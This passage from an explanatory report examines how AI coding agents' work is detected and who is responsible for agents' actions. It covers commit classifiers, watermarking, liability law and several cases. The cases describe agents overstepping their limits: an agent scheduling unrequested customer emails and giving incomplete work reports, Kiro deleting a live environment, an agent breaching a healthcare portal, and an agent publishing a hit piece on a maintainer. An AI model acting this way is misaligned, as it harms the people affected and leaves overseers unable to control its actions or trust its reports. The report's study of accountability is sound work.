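If the developer commits the agent's edit to `billing.py` without a trailer, the only evidence of authorship in the repository is the commit message and the code. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured how much a search for marks can miss. They found 850,157 commits with some trace of Claude Code in an index of public repositories from October 2025, but a search for the agent's own account, the signal most such studies rely on, found only 3.3% of them. The full count is still a minimum because it excludes commits with no trace.

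Researchers have therefore tried to infer authorship from the content. This can mean any of three tasks:

- telling an agent's work from a person's
- telling one known agent's work from another's
- finding out who wrote which part of something that several authors produced together

A detector can do well at one of these and still be useless for another.

### Telling agents' commits from people's

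For *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories. They labelled a commit as an agent's if it came from the account of Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Google Jules, or if its message had the trailer `Co-Authored-By: Claude`. They left out Codex because these rules don't find its commits. After removing ordinary bots, they labelled the rest as human, so a "human" commit is one without a recognised mark.

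They then masked the marks by deleting every line that contained an agent's signature, a notice that a tool had generated the text, a link to a tool, or a vendor's template, and by replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They tested the detectors on commits from June 2025 to August 2026 in repositories absent from the training data. Agents had made 5.9% of these commits.

The best detector on the full test learned which words are typical of agent and human commits, and reached an ROC AUC of 0.859. ROC AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did about as well on a smaller sample without special training.

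ROC AUC measures only how well a detector ranks commits. Accusing anyone also requires choosing a cut-off and flagging every commit that scores above it. On the full test, precision (the share of flagged commits that agents made) was at most 0.332. About two thirds of the commits that the best detector flagged had a human label. Its recall (the share of agents' commits that it flagged) was 0.497, so it also missed about half of the agents' commits.

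Most of the signal came from the commit message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. A detector that used only the messages reached an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.716 for one that used only the code. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, programming language and month, the best detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. If the developer in the invoice case had written "Fix invoice totals" as the commit message for the agent's code, most of the evidence would have been lost.

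### Why most accusations would be wrong

Precision depends on how common agents' commits are, as well as on the detector:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of commits that agents made, r is the recall, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of human commits that the detector flags. Horikawa and colleagues report a precision of 0.332, a recall of 0.497 and an agent share of 0.059, which together imply a false-alarm rate of about 6.3%. For 10,000 commits, this gives:

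| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' commits | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Human commits | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The detector flags half of the agents' commits and only about one in sixteen of the human ones. But there are 16 human commits for every agent commit, so most of the flagged commits are human. Of the 883 flagged, 293 (33%) are agents' work. The AUC doesn't reflect this imbalance because it compares agent and human commits in pairs, as if the two were equally common.

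With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would change with the agents' share like this:

| Agents' share of commits | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5.9% | 33% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 50% | 89% |

At a share of 5.9%, a project that wanted nine out of ten accusations to be right would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 6.3% to about 0.35% without lowering recall.

Some of the 590 flagged commits counted as human may be agents' work that nobody marked, like most of the agents' commits in the MIP\* = RE project. The true precision could therefore be higher than 33%, but these data can't show by how much, or which of the 590 commits were wrongly flagged.

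### New agents and later months

A detector in real use will encounter agents that did not exist when it was trained. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues held out one agent at a time, together with every repository in which it appeared. The detector that had learned typical words reached an AUC of only 0.524 for Claude Code, which is close to guessing, and 0.630 for Copilot. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, relied more on message length and the size of the change, and reached 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot.

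The cut-offs transferred even worse than the rankings. With a cut-off chosen on the other agents, XGBoost flagged 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Its AUC was much higher for Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, at 0.89 or above, but those tests contained few agent commits. For every held-out agent, fewer than 7% of the commits XGBoost flagged were that agent's work.

Performance also changed over time. An XGBoost detector trained only on commits from June 2025 had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026, without retraining. The likely reason is a change in how Copilot's commits reached the main branch. In February 2026, 26.3% of Copilot's commit messages contained the line "Initial plan", a leftover of its usual workflow. The share fell to 8.8% by April and later recovered.

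For Claude Code, the same detector's precision rose from 2.8% to 32.0% over the period, mainly because Claude Code's share of the tested commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. The detector never caught more than 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any month.

### Why other studies report much higher scores

Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, reports an F1 score of 97.2% for identifying which of five known agents (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code) had submitted each of 33,580 pull requests. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high.

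The test included no human pull requests, and the classifier would have to attribute a person's work to one of the five agents. The score therefore can't support the paper's suggestion that maintainers could use the model to flag AI-generated contributions. The score is also an average weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, and Codex submitted 65% of them. For Claude Code, which submitted 458, the F1 was 0.67.

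Marks probably helped the classifier too, since the paper describes no step that removes them. The classifier's most informative feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line. A later paper, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), found that on average 84% of the messages in Devin's pull requests had several lines, but only 28% did once trailers and other marks were removed. The classifier may therefore have been detecting trailers rather than a writing style.

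*AgenTag* can identify most agents from their writing even after removing trailers, tool links, templates and tool names. Using only the text of pull requests and commits, its weighted F1 was 0.947 without these marks and 0.973 with them. Claude Code was the exception, as its score fell from 0.717 to 0.446 when the marks were removed. As in the commit study, the code itself added very little.

*AgenTag* also includes the comparison with people, using 6,403 human pull requests, and reaches an F1 of 0.89. Several differences in design separate this result from the low precision for commits:

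| | Ghaleb, *Fingerprinting* | Ghaleb, *AgenTag* (human comparison) | Horikawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Which of five agents | Agent or human | Agent or human |
| Unit | Pull request | Pull request | Single commit |
| Marks removed | No step described | Yes | Yes |
| Test repositories | Could also appear in training | Could also appear in training, except in a stricter check | Never appeared in training |
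| Agents' share | 100% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Main result | F1 of 97.2% | F1 of 0.89 | Precision of at most 0.332 |

A pull request offers more evidence than a commit because it has a description and often several commit messages. *AgenTag* still reached 0.81 in the stricter check, which used only the title and description and tested on repositories not used for training.

The two studies disagree much less than it appears from their headline numbers, because most of the remaining contrast is due to the agents' share of the work tested. A detector that correctly classifies 89% of agents' work and 89% of human work would have an F1 of 0.89 on a test divided evenly between the two. If the agents' share fell to 5.9%, the detector's precision would be 34%, almost the same as the best commit detector's.

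*AgenTag* reports an AUC of 0.84 for "unseen agents", but its test differs from the one with held-out agents above. Every pull request in *AgenTag*'s test came from an agent, and the task was to detect when that agent was not one of the four known agents. The commit detectors had to tell an unfamiliar agent from a person.

### Finding the agent's lines in a shared file

The agent wrote lines 42 to 67 of `billing.py`, and people wrote most of the rest. A score for the whole file would average the two together. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, instead score each token. They train two versions of a small code model, one on human files and one on AI-generated files, and compare how probable each version finds the token:

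s = log p_AI − log p_human

A positive score means the token is more typical of AI-generated code. Subtracting the human version's result corrects for tokens, such as closing brackets, that are easy to predict whoever writes them. A second model then combines the scores into a probability for each line.

To check for false alarms, Xu and colleagues ran their detectors on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, all of which they treated as human-written. The detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the files, but the line detector flagged 17.33% of the lines. At that rate, it would highlight about 52 lines in an entirely human-written 300-line file. A reviewer could easily mistake those highlights for precise evidence.

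Mixed files are also hard for other detectors. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) tests detectors on real Python files in which language models rewrote selected passages. The better of two existing detectors reached an F1 of 0.56 for single lines. Xu and colleagues later raised this to 0.625, but their AUC for lines was 0.589, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. Half of the AI passages were no longer than two lines, which gives a detector very little text to analyze.

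### Planting a signal while the text is generated

The software that runs a model can add an artificial difference to the model's text instead of relying on natural ones. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of watermarking called implicit execution tracing for text that several agents have written together. Each agent has its own secret key.

A language model chooses each token from a list of candidates with scores. The method changes those scores slightly:

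1. The key and the preceding text determine a shuffled order of the model's vocabulary.
2. The key also determines a fixed pattern of small increases and decreases, which the software adds to the scores in that order.
3. The software restores the usual order, and the model picks a token in the normal way.

The result reads like ordinary text, but tokens that the key favours appear slightly more often than chance would predict. An auditor with a register of all the keys can repeat the shuffling with each agent's key and check how well the text fits. As a simplified example, suppose a key favours half of the vocabulary at each step. A 64-token passage by someone else would contain about 32 favoured tokens by chance, while one by the agent with that key might contain 45. The auditor slides a 64-token window along the text, finds the best-fitting key at each position, and marks a change of author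 where that key changes.

In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 81.8 to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models given only the text were right less than a third of the time. The signal did not measurably reduce the agents' scores on two sets of mathematics problems.

Nian and colleagues also used runs from the Who&When benchmark to test whether the signal helps to find the agent responsible for a failure. With the agents' names in the transcript, a small model named the right agent in 33.1 to 54.2% of cases, depending on how it read the log. When they removed the names and used the signal to recover them, the model was right in 21.5 to 24.5% of cases. Without the signal, it was right in at most 4.2%. Nian and colleagues report the same results in *Auditable Agents*, where they say such recovery is no substitute for good logging.

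The method needs cooperation from whoever controls how each model picks its tokens. The company in the invoice case rents its model, so the AI lab would have to add the signal. Rewriting the text also weakens the signal. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal, and they tested conversations, not code. Code would probably be harder to mark, because a programming language often allows only one correct next token.

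The signal exists only in the model's choices between tokens. If the agent deletes a database table, the command contains a few such choices, but none remain in the database. Similarly, no model chose the digits in `report.csv`. Adjusting the totals to carry a pattern would make them wrong, and the column headings are too short to carry one. A missing signal in the report is therefore no evidence that people produced it.

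### What inference may fairly be used for

Undisclosed AI use can do harm, for example to a project that bans AI-generated code to avoid legal risk. A detector that misses half of the agents' commits offers little protection against this, and its mistakes also harm people. If a project like Gentoo rejected every commit that the best detector flagged, and its contributors resembled those in the study, it would reject two human commits for every one by an agent.

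The mistakes would also affect some developers more than others. A developer who writes long, careful commit messages looks more like an agent, while one who tells an agent to write short messages can go undetected. Xu and colleagues found that the false alarm rate varies by programming language and, in the worst case, is about ten times the overall rate.

A wrongly accused person has little evidence to offer in their defense. Horikawa and colleagues describe a maintainer of an open-source media player who closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. The pull request added 8,770 lines across 95 files and had no agent's mark. The contributor said that AI had only completed code as they typed. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but there was not enough evidence to determine who was right.

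Inference is much fairer when a mistake does little harm. Maintainers could use it to decide which commits to read first, since an extra review barely affects the person who wrote the commit. Agents made 31.6% of the commits in the top 1% by XGBoost score, over five times their overall share. But this top 1% contained only 5.3% of all the agents' commits, so maintainers should still check the others carefully.

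Researchers can also use a detector to find labelling mistakes in their data. In *AgenTag*, 5.0% of the pull requests labelled human contained an explicit sign of AI use, such as a tool's trailer. Among the human-labelled pull requests that the detector scored as at least 90% likely to be an agent's, the figure was 39.1%, even though the detector was never given the signs.

Estimating totals is another reasonable use, because it accuses nobody. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) applies a classifier to 80 million commits to track how quickly AI-assisted programming spread. A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can correct the total for them. If q is the share of commits that it flags, then

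p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example of 10,000 commits, the detector flags 8.83%. The formula corrects this to 5.9%, the true share, without identifying which commits came from agents. The estimate is reliable only if the error rates are right for those commits. If the researcher believed the false-alarm rate was 5% when it was really 6.3%, the estimate would be 8.6%. Because the detector's performance changes from month to month, anyone who publishes such totals has to keep measuring the error rates.

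A high score on one person's work justifies, at most, asking whether they used an agent and whether they can explain the code or share the session. A project that needs reliable answers should ask everyone. Horikawa and colleagues recommend requiring disclosure, for example through a trailer that software checks. Contributors can still lie, but a project can then hold them responsible for a false statement, which is fairer than penalising them for a long commit message.

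## Who answers for what an agent did

A contributor who lies about using an agent is easy to hold to account, because a known person made a false statement. It is harder to assign responsibility for the reminder emails in the invoice case, because nobody at the company decided to send them.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose one of the 300 customers had already posted a cheque, which the company had not yet recorded. The reminder worried the customer into paying again, and the second payment led to a £40 overdraft fee. Someone who asks who is responsible for that fee could mean any of four things:

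| Kind of responsibility | What it means | Who has it for the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having helped to bring the effect about | The agent, the developer who started the session, and others |
| Answerability | Having to explain what happened and why | The company to its customers, and the developer to the company |
| Blame | Deserving criticism for a wrong act or omission | Perhaps the developer, or whoever let agents schedule jobs without approval |
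| Liability | Having a legal duty to pay or put things right | The company first, and perhaps others afterwards |

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from two senses of responsibility, answerability and blame. People are responsible in the first sense if they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, and in the second if others may rightly resent, censure or praise them. A model can generate an explanation of the nightly job, but that explanation may not match what happened, as with the false work reports.

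The four kinds of responsibility often fall on different people. A delivery firm usually has to pay when one of its drivers causes a crash at work, even if its managers did everything right. If the developer had noticed the nightly job on the second day and forgotten to delete it, they would deserve some blame even if every customer had happened to pay on time and no reminder had gone out.

### Does an autonomous agent leave a gap?

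Matthias argued that with some machines nobody can fairly be responsible at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, so the operator can predict what it will do.
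3. The makers of a learning machine do not fix its behaviour. The machine changes with experience, and nobody can simply read what it has learned.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it has information that its operator lacks or because it works too fast.
5. So there are actions over which nobody has enough control.
6. It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

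One of the paper's examples is a lift that learns its building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory and that nobody could have predicted this. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, so morality and law would have to deal with the gap.

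The third premise fits today's agents, with one adjustment. A model's weights (the numbers set during training) usually stay the same during a session, but its behaviour depends on everything in the conversation, including files the developer has never opened. The developer could not have predicted the nightly job in any detail.

The fourth premise is much weaker in the invoice case. The call that registered the job was a short piece of text, and the harness could have held it until someone read it. The company lacked control because it had not required this kind of review. This reasoning applies less to an agent that makes hundreds of calls an hour, since checking each one could take a person as much effort as doing the work.

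*Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* argues that AI systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap. A common reason for this view is that people chose to use the machine. Someone at the company decided to run an agent on the billing system, gave it access to the scheduler, and knew or should have known that agents sometimes do more than they were asked to do. People who knowingly take risks with other people's interests normally answer for the result.

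AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* notes that when automatic lifts replaced those with human operators, accountability moved from the operator to the manufacturer for a faulty design, the building's owner for poor maintenance, or a passenger for misuse. This is good evidence that responsibility can move when a human operator is removed, but those lifts followed fixed rules, unlike Matthias's lift, which rewrites its own.

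Matthias anticipated the point about choice. In a footnote, he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point" from responsibility for the missed meeting. So the disagreement is about whether someone responsible for taking a risk is also responsible for the particular harm that follows.

A company can be liable for what its agent did even if it could not control the specific action. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however good the cage was. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which weakens the argument here because the law does not always require such control. Blame depends on how foreseeable the harm was. The company deserves some blame for the reminders, because an agent that can schedule jobs may well schedule an unwanted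 one. But if the company had tested the agent, limited its permissions and required approval for new jobs, and the agent had still found some strange way to email customers, there might be nobody to blame, though the company would still owe the customer £40. That seems tolerable, because accidents that were nobody's fault happened long before there were agents.

The opposite mistake, blaming a person who had little control over an automated system, may be more common. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, warns that blame for a failure can fall on such a person, which protects the reputation of the technology much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly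 had to fly an aircraft whose state they did not understand.

In the invoice case, the developer could easily be blamed even if they had little control over what the agent did. If the harness approved commands automatically but the log recorded each one as "approved by the developer", the developer would appear responsible. Whether they had control depends on who chose the automatic setting, whether the company encouraged it, and whether anyone could have read the commands as fast as they ran, and such a log would not show any of this.

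### What courts and legislators have decided

The law has mostly avoided these puzzles by refusing to treat software as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt had consulted the chatbot on the airline's website after a grandmother's death. It answered that Moffatt could travel first and claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

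Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and found the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would easily extend to a payment reminder for money a customer does not owe, because the company sent that reminder in its own name, just as Air Canada published the chatbot's answer.

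American contract law reached a similar position before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of acting without review by a person. Under section 14, these agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they did. If the billing agent had subscribed the company to a paid address-checking service, the company could not avoid paying merely by showing that no employee had seen the order.

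Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid just because an electronic agent helped to form it, "so long as" the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act leaves other law to determine when an action is attributable. Attribution is easy when a company set up the agent to buy things. It is harder if an attacker's hidden instruction made the agent place the order, or if the seller could see that the order was a mistake.

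Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This in effect rules out the responsibility gap as a defence, but it does not make the defendant automatically liable. The company could still argue that the reminder did not cause the overdraft fee, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault.

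The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for some kinds of harm. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability towards the injured person by contract.

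The directive's main limit is the kind of damage it covers. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used purely for work, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. An overdraft fee by itself is a financial loss, so the customer in the invoice case could not claim under the directive. A customer could probably claim if an agent had wiped their family photographs.

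An outsider would find it hard to prove that a model was defective, so the directive includes rules on evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, if the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is at least likely.

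These rules cover only evidence that the defendant has. A manufacturer that never logged its agent's tool calls has no log to disclose, and Article 9 does not by itself require anyone to create one. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive with similar disclosure rules for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Whether accountability needs a log

*Auditable Agents* argues that an agent system cannot be accountable unless it is auditable. Nian and colleagues describe a five-part verdict that includes findings on what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. If accountability means reaching that verdict, the paper's claim is close to true by definition, because reaching the verdict requires adequate evidence.

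A company can be liable for what its agent did even if it kept no logs. Under strict liability, the customer with the overdraft fee could recover the £40 with the reminder, a bank statement and proof that the cheque had been in the post. *Moffatt* shows that even a claim based on fault can succeed without logs. The tribunal found, based on a screenshot and the airline's own web page, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the ruling did not depend on any.

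An injured person always needs some evidence to connect the harm to a defendant. The reminder could be connected to the company because it carried the company's name. However strict the law is, victims may have nobody to sue if an agent acts under a made-up name.

A log is much more important for finding fault. American courts sometimes describe carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

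B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that having a person approve every new scheduled job would cost the company £200 a year in staff time. Without this check, there is a 5% chance each year of an incident that costs £10,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × £10,000 = £500, so leaving out the check is careless, assuming the check would prevent nearly all such incidents. But a claimant would first have to show that the company had left it out. A record of the nightly job with "none" in the approval field would be good evidence.

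Under strict liability, the company would pay the £10,000 whether it had been careful or not. It would still have a reason to adopt the check, because £200 is less than £500. The best argument for making operators strictly liable for their agents is that the operator has to weigh the risk and the victim does not need the operator's records. The drawback is that a careful company pays as much for each incident as a careless one, and some companies might give up useful agents because of harms they could not have prevented.

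Logs also matter when several parties share a loss. Suppose the maker of the scheduling software had promised that new jobs would stay off until an administrator enabled them, but a bug switched the nightly job on at once. The company pays its customers £10,000 and then claims against the software maker. If a court put 70% of the fault on the maker, the company would recover £7,000. Without a record of when the job became active and who enabled it, the company would probably recover nothing.

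The company could compensate all 300 customers and still send another batch of reminders the following night if nobody had traced them to the job in the scheduler. To stop the next agent from doing the same thing, someone also has to find out whether the cause was an outdated guide, a vague request or an overly broad permission, because each needs a different remedy.

### Dividing the duties in advance

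Legal cases divide responsibility after something has gone wrong, while several proposals try to settle beforehand who should do what. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues published one for OpenAI in December 2023, before agents were in wide use. Their recommended practices include testing whether an agent suits a task, requiring approval for risky actions, making its activity legible to the user, monitoring it automatically, and making sure somebody can always switch it off. They distinguished the model developer, the system deployer and the user, and argued that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. This would give someone a reason to prevent each kind of harm, but it does not determine which party should be accountable.

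*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on older ideas about people who act for others. One is the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone delegates work to a person who knows more about it and may have different aims. Another is the common law of agency, which has rules for such relationships, including duties of loyalty and limits on authority. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't list forbidden methods, but it surely has implied limits. Similarly, in the invoice case, permission to correct totals does not obviously include permission to chase customers for payment.

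The analogy has limits. The standard American definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and a model cannot give legal consent. Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of managing human agents, through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

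IMDA's 2026 framework for Singapore is the most practical of the three. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before using it, to decide which actions need a person's approval, and to watch for automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right. It also advises them to assign duties explicitly, among their own teams and in contracts with model developers and tool providers. The framework is guidance, so an injured customer could not sue under it, although a court might consult it to decide what a careful company would have done.

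Applied to the invoice case, these ideas suggest a division like this:

| Party | Reasonable duty | Sign that the party failed |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Test the model and warn customers about known faults, such as incomplete reports | It knew that its agents often left scheduled jobs out of their reports and told nobody |
| Company, as deployer | Limit permissions, require approval for lasting changes, keep records | Any agent could register a job that emails customers |
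| Developer, as user | Give clear instructions and check the important results | The developer saw the job and ignored it |
| Tool provider | Offer narrow permissions and accurate records | The scheduler could not separate jobs that read data from jobs that send email |

The company has the longest list because it had the easiest opportunities to prevent the emails. This would change if the same fault appeared at hundreds of companies, since the AI lab could then fix it once for all of them.

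Contracts often divide the risk differently. Loyal Agents, a project on the duties AI agents should owe their users, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood in April 2026. All four put most of the risk of relying on the product on the user, and none accepted a duty of loyalty. Google's terms capped its liability at the greater of $200 or twelve months of fees, and xAI's at the greater of $100 or the fees paid. With a cap like xAI's, a subscriber who had paid $360 and lost $50,000 through an agent's mistake could recover at most $360 under the contract, unless local law overrode the cap.

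The business terms of OpenAI and xAI also rule out any agency relationship between the company and its customer, which means the company does not act as the customer's representative. Such a clause does not settle whether the software's actions count as the customer's own, and a court asked about the reminders would probably disregard it.

The 300 people who received the emails never agreed to these terms, so the terms don't bind them. General law determines whom they can sue, and the contracts between the lab, the company and the tool providers then determine who ultimately bears the loss. A company that builds agents can promise its customers more than its model supplier promises it, as Loyal Agents notes, but it must then bear any loss the supplier hasn't agreed to cover.

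The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and less able to detect or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. In the invoice case, that principle supports holding the company liable for the missing approval step, but it would support holding the lab liable if the fault lay in the model's training. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI.

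An Australian parliamentary committee has addressed agents specifically in an inquiry. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system. Nobody disclosed the breach until September, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI apologised and told the inquiry it would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

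The committee published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, on 24 November. Under Recommendation 22, as Neely (2026) summarises it in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that none of the recommendations is law yet.

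The wording fits the reminder emails well, because chasing unpaid invoices is the company's job whoever does it. It fits the healthcare breach less well, because breaking into a portal was nobody's job. The developer running the agent is the natural party to hold accountable for the breach, but the recommendation, at least in Neely's summary, does not divide responsibility between developers and deployers.

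### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud division what they are spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the changes were made without the usual approval from a second person.

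Amazon published a reply that blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption was brief and affected one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It also began requiring peer review for access to live systems.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon's reply does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the employees' account does not contradict Amazon's statement to the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. If the outage required both the broad role and the agent's decision, each passes the but-for test, and the dispute is about which one to call the cause. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have done the same damage, but an experienced engineer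 might have considered deleting a live environment and decided against it.

Several records would help to settle the facts:

| Open question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the engineer ask for the deletion, or did Kiro choose it? | The session's messages and tool calls |
| Did Kiro ask for permission first, as Amazon says it does by default? | The harness's approval records and settings at the time |
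| Why was the role so broad? | The history of changes to the role, with the name of whoever made each one |
| Did the engineer know how broad it was? | Perhaps nothing in the logs, though warnings and past use of the role would help |
| How long were customers without the service? | The monitoring data for Cost Explorer |

The first two answers would help most in judging the engineer. If Kiro displayed the deletion command and the engineer approved it, "user error" is a fair description. If the harness approved the command automatically under a company-wide setting, the engineer looks more like Elish's crumple zone. Nobody can tell from a log whether an engineer working by hand would have made the same choice, but Amazon could restore a copy of the environment and test how often Kiro deletes it.

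The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption that involved another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected any "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier incident affected only an internal system. Amazon's internal incident report would settle this, but outsiders cannot read it.

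A company's own account can change too. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an early version of an Amazon document about a later series of outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon maintained that only one of them had involved AI and that AI had not caused it. The deletion could have been a cover-up or a correction. Investigators could use the document's version history to find out who removed the words, but they would need the logs of the changes themselves to check whether the words were accurate.

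### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In the Kiro case, everyone knew which company had run the agent, but nobody knew who was behind the agent that publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the pull request, which was clearly AI-generated. The account responded with a link to a blog post that criticised him by name. The post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, accused him of gatekeeping and of rejecting the code only because an agent had submitted it.

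The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw. Its operator came forward anonymously within days. According to The Decoder, the operator described a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects without human help. The operator apologised to Shambaugh and denied commissioning the post or reading it before it went online.

That denial may be true, but there were reasons to doubt it. 404 Media points out that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had recently filled up with posts by people pretending to be agents. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) still lists the agent as having "allegedly" published the post. At least three explanations fit the public facts. The operator could have written or ordered the attack, or could have given the agent standing instructions that made an attack likely,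 such as to argue back when people rejected its work. The agent could also have produced it with no particular encouragement.

The blog post and the pull request look the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need the agent's standing instructions as they were that day, every message from the operator, and the tool call that published the post. If the log showed a scheduled run, no operator message between the rejection and the publication, and a model response containing the full text of the post, the operator's account would be very credible.

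The operator controlled most of these records and could have edited them before sharing them. The model providers' records of the requests would be better evidence, if they kept them. But according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator used several providers and let the agent run on a schedule, so there may be no single provider with a complete record. An investigator would have to find the provider whose model generated the post, then check whether the conversation sent to that model contained an instruction to attack Shambaugh.

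The operator is responsible in all three versions of events, because they released an agent among strangers with very little supervision. How much blame they deserve depends on which version is true, since ordering an attack is much worse than failing to foresee one. The difference could also matter in court, because a defamation claim in the United States generally requires a false statement of fact and a publisher who was at least careless.

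Shambaugh could not have learned whom to sue from even a perfect log of the session. That required a record connecting the account to a legal person, which an anonymous apology does not provide. GitHub or the blog's host might have had an email address or payment details, which a court could order them to release. If the operator had signed up with a throwaway address and paid nothing, there might have been no such record.

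## Legal duties to keep records, and the limits privacy sets

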